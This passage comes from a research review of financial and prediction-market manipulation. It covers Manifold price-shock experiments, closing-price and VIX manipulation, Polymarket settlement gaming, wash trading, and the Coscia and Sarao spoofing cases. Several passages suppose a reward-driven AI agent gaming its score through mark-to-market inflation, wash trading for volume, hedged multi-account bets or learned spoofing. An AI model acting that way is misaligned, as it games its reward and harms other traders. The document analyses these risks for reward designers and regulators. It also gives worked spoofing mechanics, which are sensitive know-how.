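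Rhode and Strumpf's oldest evidence comes from New York, where people bet on elections through brokers and bookmakers between 1880 and 1944. Party operatives bet openly, and newspapers printed the odds. Rhode and Strumpf found 19 published allegations that someone was deliberately moving the odds. In presidential races, prices generally returned to their earlier range within days. When races for governor and mayor are included, the Democrat's price was still nearly 5 cents above normal five days after an alleged manipulation in the Democrat's favour. These cases are weak evidence of whether manipulation worked, because newspapers may have blamed manipulators for price moves that real news caused.

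### Random shocks to 817 markets

To measure how much of a planted price move lasts, researchers need to know where the price would have gone without it. Rasooly and Rozzi estimated this by randomising across markets on Manifold, a site where users create markets on almost any question. Traders there used a currency called Mana, which they could buy at 100 to the dollar and donate to charity at the same rate, but not exchange for cash.

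Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned 817 yes-or-no markets to three groups. They bought "yes" in one group until the "yes" price rose by 5 percentage points, bought "no" in another until the "yes" price fell by 5 points, and left the third alone. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and again on day 60. They had planned to stop at 30 days but added the last reading because the effects were still so clear.

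The trades opened a 10-point gap between the average prices of the "yes" and "no" groups. The table shows how much of the gap remained. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

| Time since the trade | Gap in points | Share of the shock remaining | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 | 75% | 66–84% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 69% | 51–86% |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 56% | 29–82% |

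Traders made most of the correction early. They reversed a quarter of the shock in the first week and only another 6% of it over the next three weeks. The 60-day figure includes 46 markets whose questions had already been settled, so an old trade could hardly affect their prices. Excluding those markets, 59% of the shock remained after 60 days.

Events priced near 40% on Manifold had happened about 40% of the time, and Manifold had done better than several traditional prediction markets on the 2022 US midterm elections. Prices can evidently be accurate on average even when a small push to any one of them lasts for weeks.

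The way Manifold sets prices partly explains this. Manifold uses an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade, instead of the order book used by other exchanges. In the simplest version, the program holds y "yes" shares and n "no" shares, and the price of "yes" is n/(n + y). Each trade changes both holdings but keeps their product, y × n, constant. The price stays where the last trade left it until someone trades again.

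This lets us calculate how much a trader could earn by correcting the price. Rasooly and Rozzi skipped any market that would have cost more than 200 Mana, or $2, to move by 5 points. If they spent the full 200 Mana in a market priced at 50%, they would receive about 381 "yes" shares and raise the price to 55%. A trader who was certain that 50% was right could push the price back by spending 181 Mana on "no" shares. The expected profit, ignoring fees, would be 9.5 Mana, or just under ten cents, and the trader might wait months for the question to be settled, so few people would bother. However, automated traders made a large portion of the trades on Manifold, and most of the shock remained even with programs looking for such errors.

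A planted move can also last without fooling anyone. Rasooly and Rozzi simulated a market with 11 risk-averse traders, whose estimates of the event's probability were evenly spaced from 0% to 100% and didn't change with the price. An outsider pushed the price from 50% to 55%. Traders who thought the event likely then bought less, and those who thought it unlikely bet more against it. Because each would risk only a limited amount, their trades reversed only 40% of the move. With 61 traders, 82% was reversed. When the simulated traders instead adopted the market price as their own belief, the price didn't recover at all. The shifts on Manifold may have lasted because users mistook the trades for information, or because users knew better but had too little money or interest to correct the price.

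The real markets differed in the ways the model predicts. The next table groups them by their characteristics at the time of the trade and shows the share of the shock that remained after a week. Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, gave traders an outside estimate of the probability.

| Characteristic | Present, or above the median | Absent, or below the median |
|---|---|---|
| Same question on Metaculus | 53% | 77% |
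| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 49% | 81% |
| Number of traders | 67% | 83% |
| Number of comments | 69% | 84% |
| Total trading volume | 69% | 81% |

Only the difference for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5% level. Rasooly and Rozzi did not assign these characteristics at random, so busy markets may also differ from quiet ones in other ways. Even in the most resistant group, about half of the shock remained after a week. In the quarter of markets with the most traders, 63% remained.

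People might trade more carefully with real money. Rasooly and Rozzi were able to test this when Manifold introduced Sweepcash, a currency that users could redeem for dollars at about one to one. They repeated the experiment in 110 Sweepcash markets between December 2024 and February 2025. They used shocks of 4 points instead of 5 because their first paper was already circulating and they worried that more 5-point moves would look suspicious. The average trade cost $15.72.

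In the Sweepcash markets, the initial gap of 8 points fell to 5.9 after one day and to 4.6, or 58% of the shock, after six. The correction looks faster than in the Mana markets, but the Sweepcash markets were also busier. Among markets with any trading in the previous 24 hours, traders corrected 43% of the shock in Sweepcash and 51% in Mana. Real money alone seems to have made little difference, at least in amounts this small.

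### Why the answers range from minutes to months

The reward for correcting a planted trade varied widely. On TradeSports in October 2004, the people who bought from the heavy seller stood to gain at least $2,700 between them. In Iowa, $240 bought about 480 contracts at 50 cents each and moved the price by about 2.5 cents, so a correction was worth at most about $12. Undoing an average Sweepcash trade was worth around 60 cents, by the same calculation as for Mana. Traders corrected the price within minutes on TradeSports and within hours in Iowa, but the corrections were still incomplete after six days in Sweepcash and after 60 days in Mana. This pattern suggests that larger rewards bring faster corrections, but these markets also differed in almost everything else.

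Traders also need some independent idea of the right price. A presidential election has polls and constant news coverage, and regular racegoers probably agree broadly on what a horse's odds should be. Many Manifold questions had no other public estimate, so the price was the best evidence traders had. The Metaculus comparison supports this explanation, but not conclusively.

A planted 44-point fall in three minutes with no news is much harder to believe than a planted 5-point rise in an obscure market. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that very small trades do little and very large ones lack credibility, so a moderate trade may have the most lasting effect. They didn't vary trade size within either experiment, so this remains a guess.

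Some of the disagreement may be due to sample size. Rhode and Strumpf had eleven trading sessions, and a study that small can easily miss a modest effect that lasts for weeks. Their finding that prices returned to normal within hours is good evidence against a large lasting shift but weaker evidence against a small one.

Rasooly and Rozzi expect a price shock of a given size to last longer in a very high-value market. Undoing it would cost more, which matters if traders have limited money, and other people might take an expensive trade as a stronger sign that the trader knows something. The slower recovery in Iowa's later, larger market fits their prediction, though inexperienced traders could also explain it. The Manifold comparisons, however, suggest that larger markets are safer. Testing the prediction in a very high-value market would be expensive, and nobody has done it.

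### When people stop trusting the price

A manipulator may care less about the price itself than about influencing people who use it to judge an asset's value. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea and Porter (2008) asked outsiders to forecast an asset's value from prices alone, and gave some traders a stake in those forecasts. These traders tried to manipulate the price, but the forecasts became no less accurate. Deck, Lin and Porter (2013) found the opposite. According to Choo and colleagues' summary, manipulators made prices completely uninformative, and inexperienced forecasters' predictions tended to be biased away from the true value.

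Choo and colleagues then tested what happens when people merely suspect manipulation. They ran 196 short markets with 168 participants, in groups of eight traders and four managers. Each market had three possible states of the world and three contracts, one of which would pay. Half the traders learned that one of the two false states was false, and the other half learned the same about the other, so together they had enough information to identify the true state. After two minutes of trading, the managers looked at the transaction prices and voted on a policy. The right policy earned them 400 units, a wrong one cost them 400, and a safe option paid 100.

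In some rounds, two of the eight traders were manipulators, who would earn 1,000 units if the managers chose a policy that these traders knew to be wrong. Half of the groups heard at the start of each round whether manipulators were present, while the other half knew only that there was a 50% chance.

In markets without manipulators, the true contract had the highest price 93% of the time when everyone knew there were none, and 95% of the time when people weren't sure. Prices were just as useful under suspicion, but managers relied on them less, and the share of votes that followed the highest price fell from 89.3% to 75.6%. The suspicious managers would have averaged 374 units if they had always followed the highest price, but their actual votes were worth 237.

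Real manipulators did more damage. The true contract had the highest price in 75% of markets when their presence was announced and in 68% when it wasn't. Only about 58% of votes followed the highest price. On average, the managers' votes were worth less than the safe option, although following the highest price would still have been worth more. The manipulators earned an average of 605 units when announced and 667 when not. They would have received 250 by doing nothing if the managers had then chosen the right policy. They succeeded mostly by obscuring which contract was true, since they usually couldn't raise the false contract's price above the true one's.

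The announcement seems to have helped the other traders a little, but prices were still much less accurate than without manipulators. The experiment doesn't refute Hanson and Oprea's model, because the participants couldn't gather more information in response.

Accurate prices may not restore trust either. Choo and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu in which markets performed better than group discussions when some participants had a reason to mislead the rest. Both the participants and outside observers still trusted the groups more.

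### Random trades and deliberate ones

In the field experiments, chance decided the direction of the trade, and the researchers fixed its size in advance. A trader who wanted to move prices could do better. Rasooly and Rozzi think their results somewhat understate the danger, because a manipulator could bet repeatedly on one market and vary the amounts. Posting persuasive comments might help too. The results also suggest where to start: quiet markets with no outside estimate, and linked contracts that the manipulator can trade together so that the move looks like news. (Manifold also let most users settle the markets they had created, an opening that these experiments left alone.)

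The laboratory manipulators could adjust to what they saw, but only within a session of 14 two-minute markets, and Choo and colleagues found that experience had no systematic effect on prices. None of these experiments used an optimiser that tries thousands of trades, measures how others respond and keeps whatever works. So even if traders quickly correct the effect of a random trade, they may not do so when an agent has chosen the trade because the effects of similar ones lasted.

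The field experiments also measured prices, which can differ from a manipulator's reward. In the Manifold example, the 381 "yes" shares cost 200 Mana, an average price of 52.5%. Selling them all after other traders had pushed the price partway back would produce a loss. But if an agent's score values its holdings at the current price, the position shows a gain as long as the price stays above 52.5%, meaning that at least half of the shock remains. In the main experiment, more than half remained on average after 60 days. An agent scored this way could therefore have shown a small profit two months later by buying at random, without learning anything about the questions.

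## Trading records: how common manipulation is and how fast prices recover

Researchers who plant trades know which price moves are false. People who manipulate markets for money choose the market, size and timing that suit them, and they don't disclose which trades are manipulative. Studies of real manipulation therefore have to identify it first, usually from records that don't show why people traded.

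### Signs of manipulation in a trading record

Most studies look for trades that an ordinary investor would have little reason to make. An investor who wants to own a share tries to buy it cheaply, often in small pieces. Buying a large amount in the last minute of the day costs more than necessary, which makes sense if the buyer cares more about the official closing price than the cost. Such trades are more suspicious if they are most common when a small price change would alter a payout, and if the price soon falls back, since the effect of real news should last. But a fund that has to buy at the close for innocent reasons can produce much the same pattern.

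Many records also don't show whether the buyer or the seller started each trade, which researchers need to know to measure price impact. They often have to guess from changes in the order book. In *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, Dubach (2026) checked such guesses for Polymarket, which records every trade on a public blockchain. The guesses were right about 59% of the time, compared with about 80% on stock exchanges and 50% for a coin toss. Using the true directions reversed the sign of the estimated price impact in 60% of the busiest markets in one week and 43% in another.

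Studying spoofing requires even better data, because canceled orders never become trades. Lee, Eom and Park (2013), in *Microstructure-based manipulation*, had every order and trade on the Korea Exchange, with the individual accounts identified. They found investors placing orders that had little chance of being filled but made supply or demand look lopsided. The tactic depended on what the exchange disclosed about its order book at the time, so it exploited the exchange's disclosure rules as well as deceiving other traders. Lee and colleagues had to infer intent from the pattern of orders, but the account data let them see what else the same investor was doing.

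### Closing prices

Marking the close means trading near the end of a session to shift the official closing price. In *Measuring closing price manipulation*, Comerton-Forde and Putniņš (2007) used litigation records from 1997 to 2005 to collect 160 instances (each one stock on one day) on four US and Canadian exchanges. They compared trading at the end of each manipulated day with the same stock's earlier trading, and subtracted the change in other stocks on the same exchange. As a second check, they matched each manipulated stock with 20 similar ones.

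Manipulation raised end-of-day prices by 1.6% to 2.5%, about five times the usual late movement, and trades came more than three times as often. By 11 the next morning, prices had fallen back by about the same amount. The exchanges were closed overnight, so other traders corrected the price within the first hour and a half of the new session. The effect was about twice as large in rarely traded stocks as in busier ones.

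Regulators are more likely to notice large price jumps, so a sample of prosecuted cases may exaggerate how much manipulation typically distorts prices. This sample is less biased than it could have been, because investigators who catch a trader also check that trader's other orders. The 160 instances came from only six legal cases, and regulators probably wouldn't have spotted most of them separately.

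Unprosecuted manipulation is harder to count. In *Stock Price Manipulation*, Comerton-Forde and Putniņš (2014) estimated how much there is using detection controlled estimation. They explain the method with an invented population of 100 people, half with high IQs and half with low IQs. Each half contains ten manipulators. Regulators catch nine of the manipulators with low IQs but only one with a high IQ. Someone who counted convictions would conclude that 10% of people manipulate and that nearly all of them have low IQs.

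Suppose that the manipulators are also the ten people in each half who are most willing to take risks. Among those with low IQs, regulators have caught nine of the ten risk-takers. If the same 90% rate applies to the ten risk-takers with high IQs, that half has nine manipulators too. The total is then 18, which is much closer to the true 20. The method works if at least one characteristic predicts manipulation but not detection, or detection but not manipulation. For closing prices, Comerton-Forde and Putniņš could use the price's reversal the next morning, which can alert a regulator but comes too late to affect the decision to manipulate.

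They applied the method to 184 prosecuted instances and about 1.25 million other combinations of stock and day. They estimated that traders had manipulated about 1.1% of closing prices, and that for each prosecuted instance there were another 308 to 326 that regulators had missed or not prosecuted. At that rate, a stock that trades 250 days a year would average nearly three manipulated closing prices a year.

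The estimate is imprecise. The 184 instances came from eight legal cases about trading between 1998 and 2005, and exchanges have since changed how they set closing prices. The model can count a type of manipulation that regulators never prosecute, but only if it shares some characteristics with the types they do prosecute.

The prosecution rate is low partly because intent is hard to prove. Regulators often need a recorded phone call or an email, and without either, they sometimes just warn the trader. Manipulators also avoid attention by trading less aggressively. In the 1% of cases where manipulation was most likely according to the model, the estimated chance that automated surveillance would detect it was 0.06%, compared with 4.5% in the other cases.

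Manipulation was more common on the last day of a month or quarter, especially in stocks that mutual funds held heavily. Funds commonly value their holdings at closing prices, and the results affect a manager's pay and the fund's ranking against competitors. Some managers apparently manipulated closing prices to improve those results, as an agent could if it were scored by its account value at a known time.

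Prosecution seems to deter manipulation. A 1% increase in a regulator's inflation-adjusted budget per stock was associated with 2% less manipulation and a 1.5% higher rate of prosecution. But sanctions can take years, whereas traders corrected these prices the next morning. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš searched legal records up to the start of 2009 and found no case about trading after 2005, which they attribute to the time it takes to prosecute.

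### The VIX and its innocent explanations

The VIX measures how much investors expect the US stock market to move over the next 30 days. The exchange company Cboe calculates it from the prices of many options on the S&P 500 share index. Some of these options would pay out only after a large market move, and few people trade them. VIX futures pay according to a special settlement value, calculated from an opening auction of the same options. A trader with a large VIX position could therefore try to profit by moving the prices of a few rarely traded options.

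Griffin and Shams (2018), in *Manipulation in the VIX?*, found that trading jumped at settlement, but only in options that entered the calculation and would pay nothing at the current level of the S&P 500. The jump was larger in options with more influence on the result. According to BloombergQuint's *Is the VIX Being Gamed?*, Cboe replied that traders were replacing their expiring VIX futures with options. That would produce much the same pattern, because someone who wants to keep the same exposure needs to buy the options that make up the index.

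Griffin and Shams tested for this by comparing two kinds of option, looking at how many contracts remained open around settlement, and examining a similar European index that settles by a different procedure. They concluded that the evidence fit manipulation, not hedging or coordinated trading by people who only wanted a busy market.

Saha, Malkiel and Rinaudo disagreed in *Has the VIX Been Manipulated?* (2018). They modelled the daily closing level of the VIX from the behaviour of the S&P 500 between 1998 and 2007, and the model fitted later years just as well. They found that unusual values on 234 expiration days were no more common than chance would produce, and they found nothing artificial about the settlement prices. However, they acknowledge that closing levels can't reveal manipulation in the morning auction if its effect has faded by the afternoon. Their model also left about a quarter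 of the variation unexplained. By a rough calculation, its typical error was about 4 points on an index that averaged 20, so it could easily miss a smaller distortion.

Manuel Leininger of the University of Konstanz later studied data from 2011 to 2018 that separated customers, such as hedge funds and money managers, from other traders. According to the summary in Harbourfront Technologies' *VIX Manipulation* (2024), customers moved auction prices in the direction that paid them and spread their trades across the options in proportion to each one's influence on the VIX.

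The direction of the trades doesn't distinguish manipulation from hedging. A hedger who replaces expiring VIX futures with options also pushes the settlement value up and gains on the futures. The extra cost of the options cancels that gain if the trader replaces the whole position, but a trader who buys far fewer options makes a profit. To tell a manipulator from a hedger, researchers would need to compare each trader's expiring position with the options that trader bought.

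Courthouse News reported that two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, had opened investigations but announced no findings.

A similar pattern in the S&P 500 shows how easily researchers can mistake something else for manipulation. Baltussen, Terstegge and Whelan (2024) found that share prices tend to rise before the opening on the third Friday of the month, when many derivatives settle, and fall back once the payouts are fixed. They estimate that this transfers about $3.5 billion a year between the two sides of S&P 500 options alone. When the trade publication Risk.net first reported on the pattern, in *‘Witching day’ price spikes point to options market manipulation*, the researchers saw no explanation other than manipulation. By 2024 they recognized that the same rise and fall could come from market makers, who have to adjust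 their hedges as options approach expiry.

### Five-minute bets on Bitcoin

A contract that Polymarket launched on February 12, 2026 gave researchers a better view of manipulation, because they could observe trading before the contract existed, while it ran and after its settlement rule changed. The contract pays $1 if Bitcoin ends a five-minute period higher than it started, and nothing otherwise. The result depended on a single reading from an oracle that averages prices across major exchanges. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) measured what happened on Binance, the largest of these exchanges.

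After the contract was introduced, net buying or selling of Bitcoin on Binance in the last ten seconds of each period rose by about 50%. The increase was 3.9 times as large in the 6% of periods when the two outcomes were about equally likely just before the end as in the other periods. In these close periods, about a quarter of the price move reversed within ten seconds after settlement.

Dai and colleagues then picked out the tenth of periods with the most unusual late trading, about 1,600 in all, and classed them as manipulated. When the late trades in these periods went against a side that the market gave a 90% to 100% chance of winning, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal periods. Real news in the last ten seconds could also produce this difference, since it would bring heavy trading and make favourites lose. However, news wouldn't explain why the price then fell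 back, or why the bursts of late trading began when the contract was introduced.

Dai and colleagues also considered whether hedging could explain the trades. A market maker who has sold the contract can offset the risk by buying Bitcoin, but they argue that almost no risk is left to hedge once the outcome is nearly certain, and that a hedger would buy gradually, not in one burst at the end. The second argument seems stronger than the first, because an outcome that ten seconds of trading can overturn was still uncertain.

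Because every trade was public, Dai and colleagues could also see who made money. They identified 821 wallets (blockchain accounts) as likely manipulators. Over two months, these wallets gained $8.2 million in the suspicious periods and broke even the rest of the time. In the suspicious periods, ordinary traders lost $7.6 million and market makers lost $0.6 million. The wallets were chosen because they had gained in those periods, which partly explains their large profit. Their failure to profit at other times is more informative.

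In August 2026, about six weeks after the study first appeared, Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price. From August 14 the average covered the final 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds moved the settlement price by only a sixth as much. The bursts largely disappeared, and the trades that remained no longer changed who won. Applying the same selection rule to the 79 days before the change gives 921 wallets with gains of $7.4 million. Over the next 79 days, those wallets made $8,000. An averaged price also gives hedgers less reason to trade in the last seconds, so the drop in bursts is better evidence against late news as the cause than against hedging. Manipulation still seems the most likely explanation for most of the pattern.

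A longer contract period also seems to reduce manipulation. At the end of Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contracts, which used the same settlement rule as the original five-minute ones, trading rose by only about 7% and the price didn't reverse.

The study's model and Hanson and Oprea's reach different conclusions about accuracy. Market makers on the Bitcoin exchange can't tell whether a late buyer knows something or is pushing the price, so they move their prices less in response to every trade. This makes trading cheaper but the settlement price less informative. In Hanson and Oprea's model, the chance to profit from a manipulator leads traders to do more research, but five minutes leaves little time for that.

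### The price recovers, the manipulator keeps the money

Manipulators can profit even if the price recovers quickly, though researchers often find a quick reversal reassuring. The contract had already paid by the time the price of Bitcoin fell back. A fund manager whose holdings looked more valuable at the end of the quarter may also keep the bonus when the shares drop the next morning.

The designer of a reward could fix the second problem by valuing the holdings at a later price. If traders had corrected the price by then, an agent that had pushed up the close would gain nothing. This wouldn't help with the Bitcoin contract, because the agent would be holding cash.

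The manipulator's gain can also be much smaller than the harm. Leininger estimated that deviations in the VIX settlement value caused $4.7 billion of distortions, while customers earned $91 million from them, about 2% of that total. Most of the rest presumably went to people who happened to hold the right position. An agent's profit is therefore a poor guide to how much damage it did, and a fine equal to that profit would leave most of the losses uncompensated.

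In a pump-and-dump scheme, the manipulator sells before the price falls, so the scheme can succeed even if traders later correct the price fully. These schemes can last much longer than manipulation of a closing price. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš describe Rajesh Aggarwal and Guojun Wu's study of US prosecutions, in which the manipulation lasted a median of 202 days and a maximum of 1,373. Prices generally rose during the manipulation and fell afterwards. Like the closing-price cases, this sample is skewed toward large price changes, because regulators are more likely to pursue schemes that cause them.

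Researchers have documented the same pattern in cryptocurrencies, where anyone can create a new token and few people know what it should be worth. Manipulators also have to attract buyers, which is easier in a busy market. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025) searched the trading of meme coins, tokens that usually begin as an internet joke, for days when volume rose more than 500% while the price moved less than 5%. It then checked the detailed records for signs of wash trading, such as the same addresses both buying and selling. It found strong evidence in 1,014 of these suspicious events, or 31%, across 282 tokens. Because these figures cover only markets that already looked suspicious, they don't measure how common wash trading is among meme coins in general.

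### Wash trading

Traders can make wash trades, with themselves or a partner, without moving the price, so studies that look for price reversals will miss these trades. Most cryptocurrency exchanges also don't name traders in their public records. *Detecting unusual trading patterns on cryptocurrency exchanges by means of complexity measures* (2026) points out that researchers usually can't classify a single trade on these exchanges as fake and have to look for unusual statistical patterns across many trades.

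Cong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Crypto Wash Trading*, did this for 29 exchanges over four months in 2019. One test used Benford's law, under which about 30% of the numbers in many natural sets begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. Another used people's habit of trading round amounts. Regulated exchanges passed, while many unregulated ones showed clear anomalies.

They then used round trade sizes to estimate how much volume was fake. Programs that generate fake trades tend to choose random sizes, which are rarely round, but some genuine trades aren't round either. Suppose regulated exchanges have $2 of unrounded trading for every $1 of round trading. If an unregulated exchange reports $10 million of round trades and $90 million of unrounded ones, we would expect only $20 million of the unrounded trades to be genuine, so the other $70 million is probably fake. Using this method, they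 estimated that wash trades made up an average of 77.5% of the volume on unregulated exchanges.

The calculation assumes that genuine traders behave similarly on regulated and unregulated exchanges. If legitimate trading programs are more common on unregulated exchanges, the calculation will count some of their trades as fake. Cong and colleagues ran several checks for this and still found very high rates of fake trading, but nobody outside those exchanges could see who made each trade.

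Polymarket's public records allow a more direct approach. In *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026) scored each wallet on how consistently it closed the positions it opened. Wash traders do this, but so do honest market makers, who mostly trade with people who don't. The researchers therefore repeatedly adjusted each wallet's score towards the scores of its trading partners until the scores stopped changing. This lowered market makers' scores, while wallets that traded mainly with each other kept high ones.

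The Columbia University study classified nearly 25% of all Polymarket volume up to October 2025 as likely wash trading. The share was close to 60% in December 2024, under 5% by May 2025 and back up to about 20% in early October. It also varied by subject, from 45% in sports to 3% in cryptocurrency markets. The true figures are unknown, but transfers of money between the suspected wallets provide some independent support for these estimates. In some groups, tens of thousands of wallets traded almost entirely with each other.

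Dubach's figures for early 2026 are much lower. In a sample of 600 Polymarket markets, the median share of wash trading was 1% and the highest was 22%. Both studies may be right, because Dubach counted only trades in which someone was their own counterparty and treated the result as a lower bound. A group that spread its trades over many wallets could escape detection. More than half of the sampled markets were also cryptocurrency markets, where Sirolly and colleagues had found the least wash trading.

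Traders can adapt to a detector. An older method looked for closed loops, in which a set of trades leaves every wallet with what it started with. When Sirolly and colleagues applied it to Polymarket, it missed much of the volume their method had flagged, because many groups traded in irregular chains that never closed. Their method presumably has blind spots too, so a drop in measured wash trading could mean that people stopped or that they found a way to avoid detection.

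### Why volume is easier to game than profit

An agent can profit from trading only if someone else loses money or pays for a service. It can't profit by trading with itself, because one account's gain is the other's loss, but these trades still add to the recorded volume. With two accounts and no fees, an agent could trade the same $1,000 between them 100 times a day and record $100,000 of volume without changing its total wealth.

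In practice, an agent that traded with itself would probably lose a little money, because outsiders sometimes take one side of a trade. Sirolly and colleagues found that groups of wash traders typically lost money on Polymarket. An agent rewarded for profit would learn to stop, but one rewarded for volume would keep going. Many of the wash traders kept going too, apparently because they expected Polymarket to give a new cryptocurrency to its most active users. Polymarket charged no trading fees at the time and didn't check identities, so one person could run many wallets cheaply.

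Rankings can magnify the effect of fake trades. Cong and colleagues found that an exchange whose reported volume was 70% fake rose 46 places on a popular ranking site, which brought it attention and potentially customers. Polymarket's home page ranked markets by trading volume over the previous 24 hours, so wash trades could draw real traders to a chosen market.

Ranking accounts by profit brings back part of the problem. An agent with two accounts can bet on both sides of the same event, and one account will make a large profit. If the score counts only the better account, the agent looks like a good forecaster without having forecast anything. A designer who rewards profit therefore needs to add up the profits and losses of every account the agent controls, which is difficult on an exchange where anyone can open thousands.

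Other traders have little reason to correct inflated volume, because they can earn money by selling an overpriced asset but not by pointing out fake trades. Corrections have come mainly from rule changes. After research exposed the problem, ranking sites such as CoinMarketCap and CoinGecko stopped relying on reported volume alone and began filtering out suspicious trades. Charging a fee on each trade would also help, because faking more volume would then cost more. At 0.1% a trade, the agent with $1,000 would lose $100 a day on its $100,000 of daily volume, which it could keep up for less than two weeks unless someone paid it to continue.

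## Prosecuted cases of deceptive orders

A spoofer places orders intending to cancel them and makes money only if other traders respond to those orders, whereas a wash trader can inflate volume without anyone else reacting. Prosecutions for spoofing are also unusually informative because investigators obtained the traders' emails, programs and own explanations, which trading records don't include.

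### How false orders make money

Suppose a spoofer wants to buy 100 shares at $10.00 when the lowest offer is $10.02. The table shows the honest orders and the orders the spoofer adds.

| Price | Honest orders | Spoofer's orders |
|---|---|---|
| $10.04 | | Sell 900 (false) |
| $10.03 | Sell 300 | Sell 900 (false) |
| $10.02 | Sell 300 | |
| $10.00 | | Buy 100 (real) |
| $9.99 | Buy 300 | |
| $9.98 | Buy 200 | |

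The spoofer places the real order first, which leaves 600 shares on each side of the book and a mid price of $10.01. The false orders then raise the number of shares for sale to 2,400, four times the number that buyers want. These orders probably won't trade, because a buyer would have to take all the cheaper shares first.

Other traders have learned from watching the order book how prices usually move. Suppose the price is equally likely to rise or fall by 2 cents when buy and sell orders are balanced, but falls 80% of the time when sell orders outnumber buy orders four to one. Someone who holds 100 shares and sees that four-to-one imbalance expects a price of $10.01 + 0.2 × $0.02 − 0.8 × $0.02 = $9.998. Selling at $10.00, which would have meant giving up a cent before the imbalance appeared, now looks slightly better than waiting. The holder sells to the spoofer, who immediately cancels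 the false orders. The spoofer then reverses the process, offering the 100 shares at $10.02 and placing large false buy orders below. If someone buys the shares, the spoofer has made $2 before fees.

In this example, the holder sells only if the chance of a fall seems to be above 75%. A trader who had learned nothing from the book would still value the shares at $10.01 and refuse to sell. Spoofing therefore exploits the adaptation that is supposed to protect a market. As with bluffed purchases, traders could protect themselves by becoming more sceptical, but they would then also respond less to genuine orders.

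### Michael Coscia

In 2011 the trader Michael Coscia ran a spoofing program on futures exchanges in the United States and Britain. *Final Notice* (2013), from Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, describes one cycle in Brent crude oil. The program bid for 17 contracts at $115.86 a barrel, when the lowest offer was $115.88. Over the next quarter of a second it added sell orders for 122, 85 and 54 contracts, each at a lower price than the last. Other traders sold it the 17 contracts at $115.86, and within 33 milliseconds the program had cancelled all three sell orders. It then reversed the pattern and sold the 17 contracts at $115.88. The cycle took about 0.6 seconds and made $340.

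The average displayed order in that market was for two contracts. Coscia's large orders typically made up 75% of everything on offer near the best price, which made them hard for other programs to ignore. The FCA concluded that his counterparties were mostly automated systems. Coscia's programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy", which the programmer took to mean getting a reaction from other algorithms.

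Coscia said that he had watched the screen for years and noticed more trading when one side of the order book was larger than the other. An agent learning by trial and error could discover the same pattern and, like Coscia, would not need to know why it held.

In *USA v. Michael Coscia*, the appeal judge Ripple (2017) wrote that Coscia's program placed more than 450,000 large orders in about ten weeks and earned $1.4 million. The victims included professional trading firms. Citadel lost $480 in 400 milliseconds, Teza Technologies lost $10,000 in an hour, and a witness from XTX Markets estimated that firm's losses in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. According to the FCA, at least one significant participant stopped trading on the British exchange because of Coscia.

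The British exchange, ICE Futures Europe, found the pattern with a monitoring tool. Coscia stopped using the program once the exchange told him of its concerns, so surveillance ended the practice within weeks. The FCA did not fine him until July 2013, just under two years after he started, when it imposed a penalty of about $903,000. The CFTC (2013), the US futures regulator, ordered him and his company to pay a $1.4 million penalty and give up $1.4 million in profits, and banned them from trading for a year. The Chicago exchange group CME fined them another $800,000. A jury convicted Coscia in 2015, and he received a three-year prison sentence, which the appeals court upheld in 2017.

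He began spoofing despite a US ban that had taken effect about three weeks earlier. He stopped because an exchange spotted the tactic and warned him.

### Navinder Sarao

Warnings had much less effect on Navinder Sarao, who traded from London in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. He later admitted to spoofing on and off from April 2010 to April 2015. The *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois describes his methods.

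Sarao's main program placed four to six large sell orders, usually at least three price steps above the lowest offer. Whenever the market moved, the program moved all of them by the same amount within about half a second, so they stayed visible but were unlikely to trade. Together, the orders were worth about $129 million on average. Sarao switched the program on 3,653 times, for about seven minutes at a time, and the price typically fell by slightly more than one step. Of the 19,888 orders the program placed, only 90 traded even in part.

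A second program exploited a rule of the exchange. CME fills orders at the same price in the sequence they arrived, and sends an order to the back of the queue if its owner makes it larger. When another trader's order of a certain size joined the queue behind Sarao's, the program added one contract to his order, which moved it behind the new one. This let Sarao place large orders at the best price with little risk that they would trade.

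He also manually placed orders for 2,000 contracts and cancelled them within seconds. His real trades against these orders were more than 16 times as profitable per contract as his other real trades. He chose when to use the tactic, so some of that difference may reflect good timing. The court attributed $12.9 million of profit to the three methods together.

Sarao worried that other traders would learn to ignore him, and he adapted at least as quickly as they did. He told a programmer that if he kept using the same order sizes, "people will become aware of what I am doing", and asked for an easy way to vary them. Three days later he complained that traders were trading against his false orders and costing him money, and he asked for more changes.

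The FBI agent LaBerta (2015) reported in *Criminal Complaint* that the price typically rebounded when Sarao switched off his main program. This correction by other traders was predictable, so Sarao profited from it as well as from the fall. He repeatedly sold contracts and bought them back for less while the program was pushing the price down, then repeatedly bought contracts and sold them for more when he switched it off.

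CME first contacted Sarao in March 2009 about orders he was entering and cancelling before the market opened. A year later, it told his broker that Sarao had just received 1,613 messages in five minutes, each rejecting an order as not in the book. LaBerta believed that these messages appeared when someone tried to trade with an order Sarao had already cancelled. Sarao apologised and said he had been showing a friend what high-frequency traders did all day. When the German exchange Eurex asked about his orders in July 2010, he falsely replied that he entered and deleted all of them by hand.

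British police arrested him in April 2015. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty, and the US court ordered him to give up the $12.9 million and pay a penalty of twice that amount. He spent four months in a London jail. A judge later sentenced him to a year of home detention, according to Bloomberg's *Trader Blamed for 2010 Flash Crash Gets No Jail for Spoofing* (2020). The sentence came nearly ten years after the first spoofing he admitted.

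### Did Sarao cause the flash crash?

In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The Dow Jones index was already down more than 300 points when it lost another 600 between 1:42 and 1:47 p.m. Chicago time. Many later accounts blame Sarao alone.

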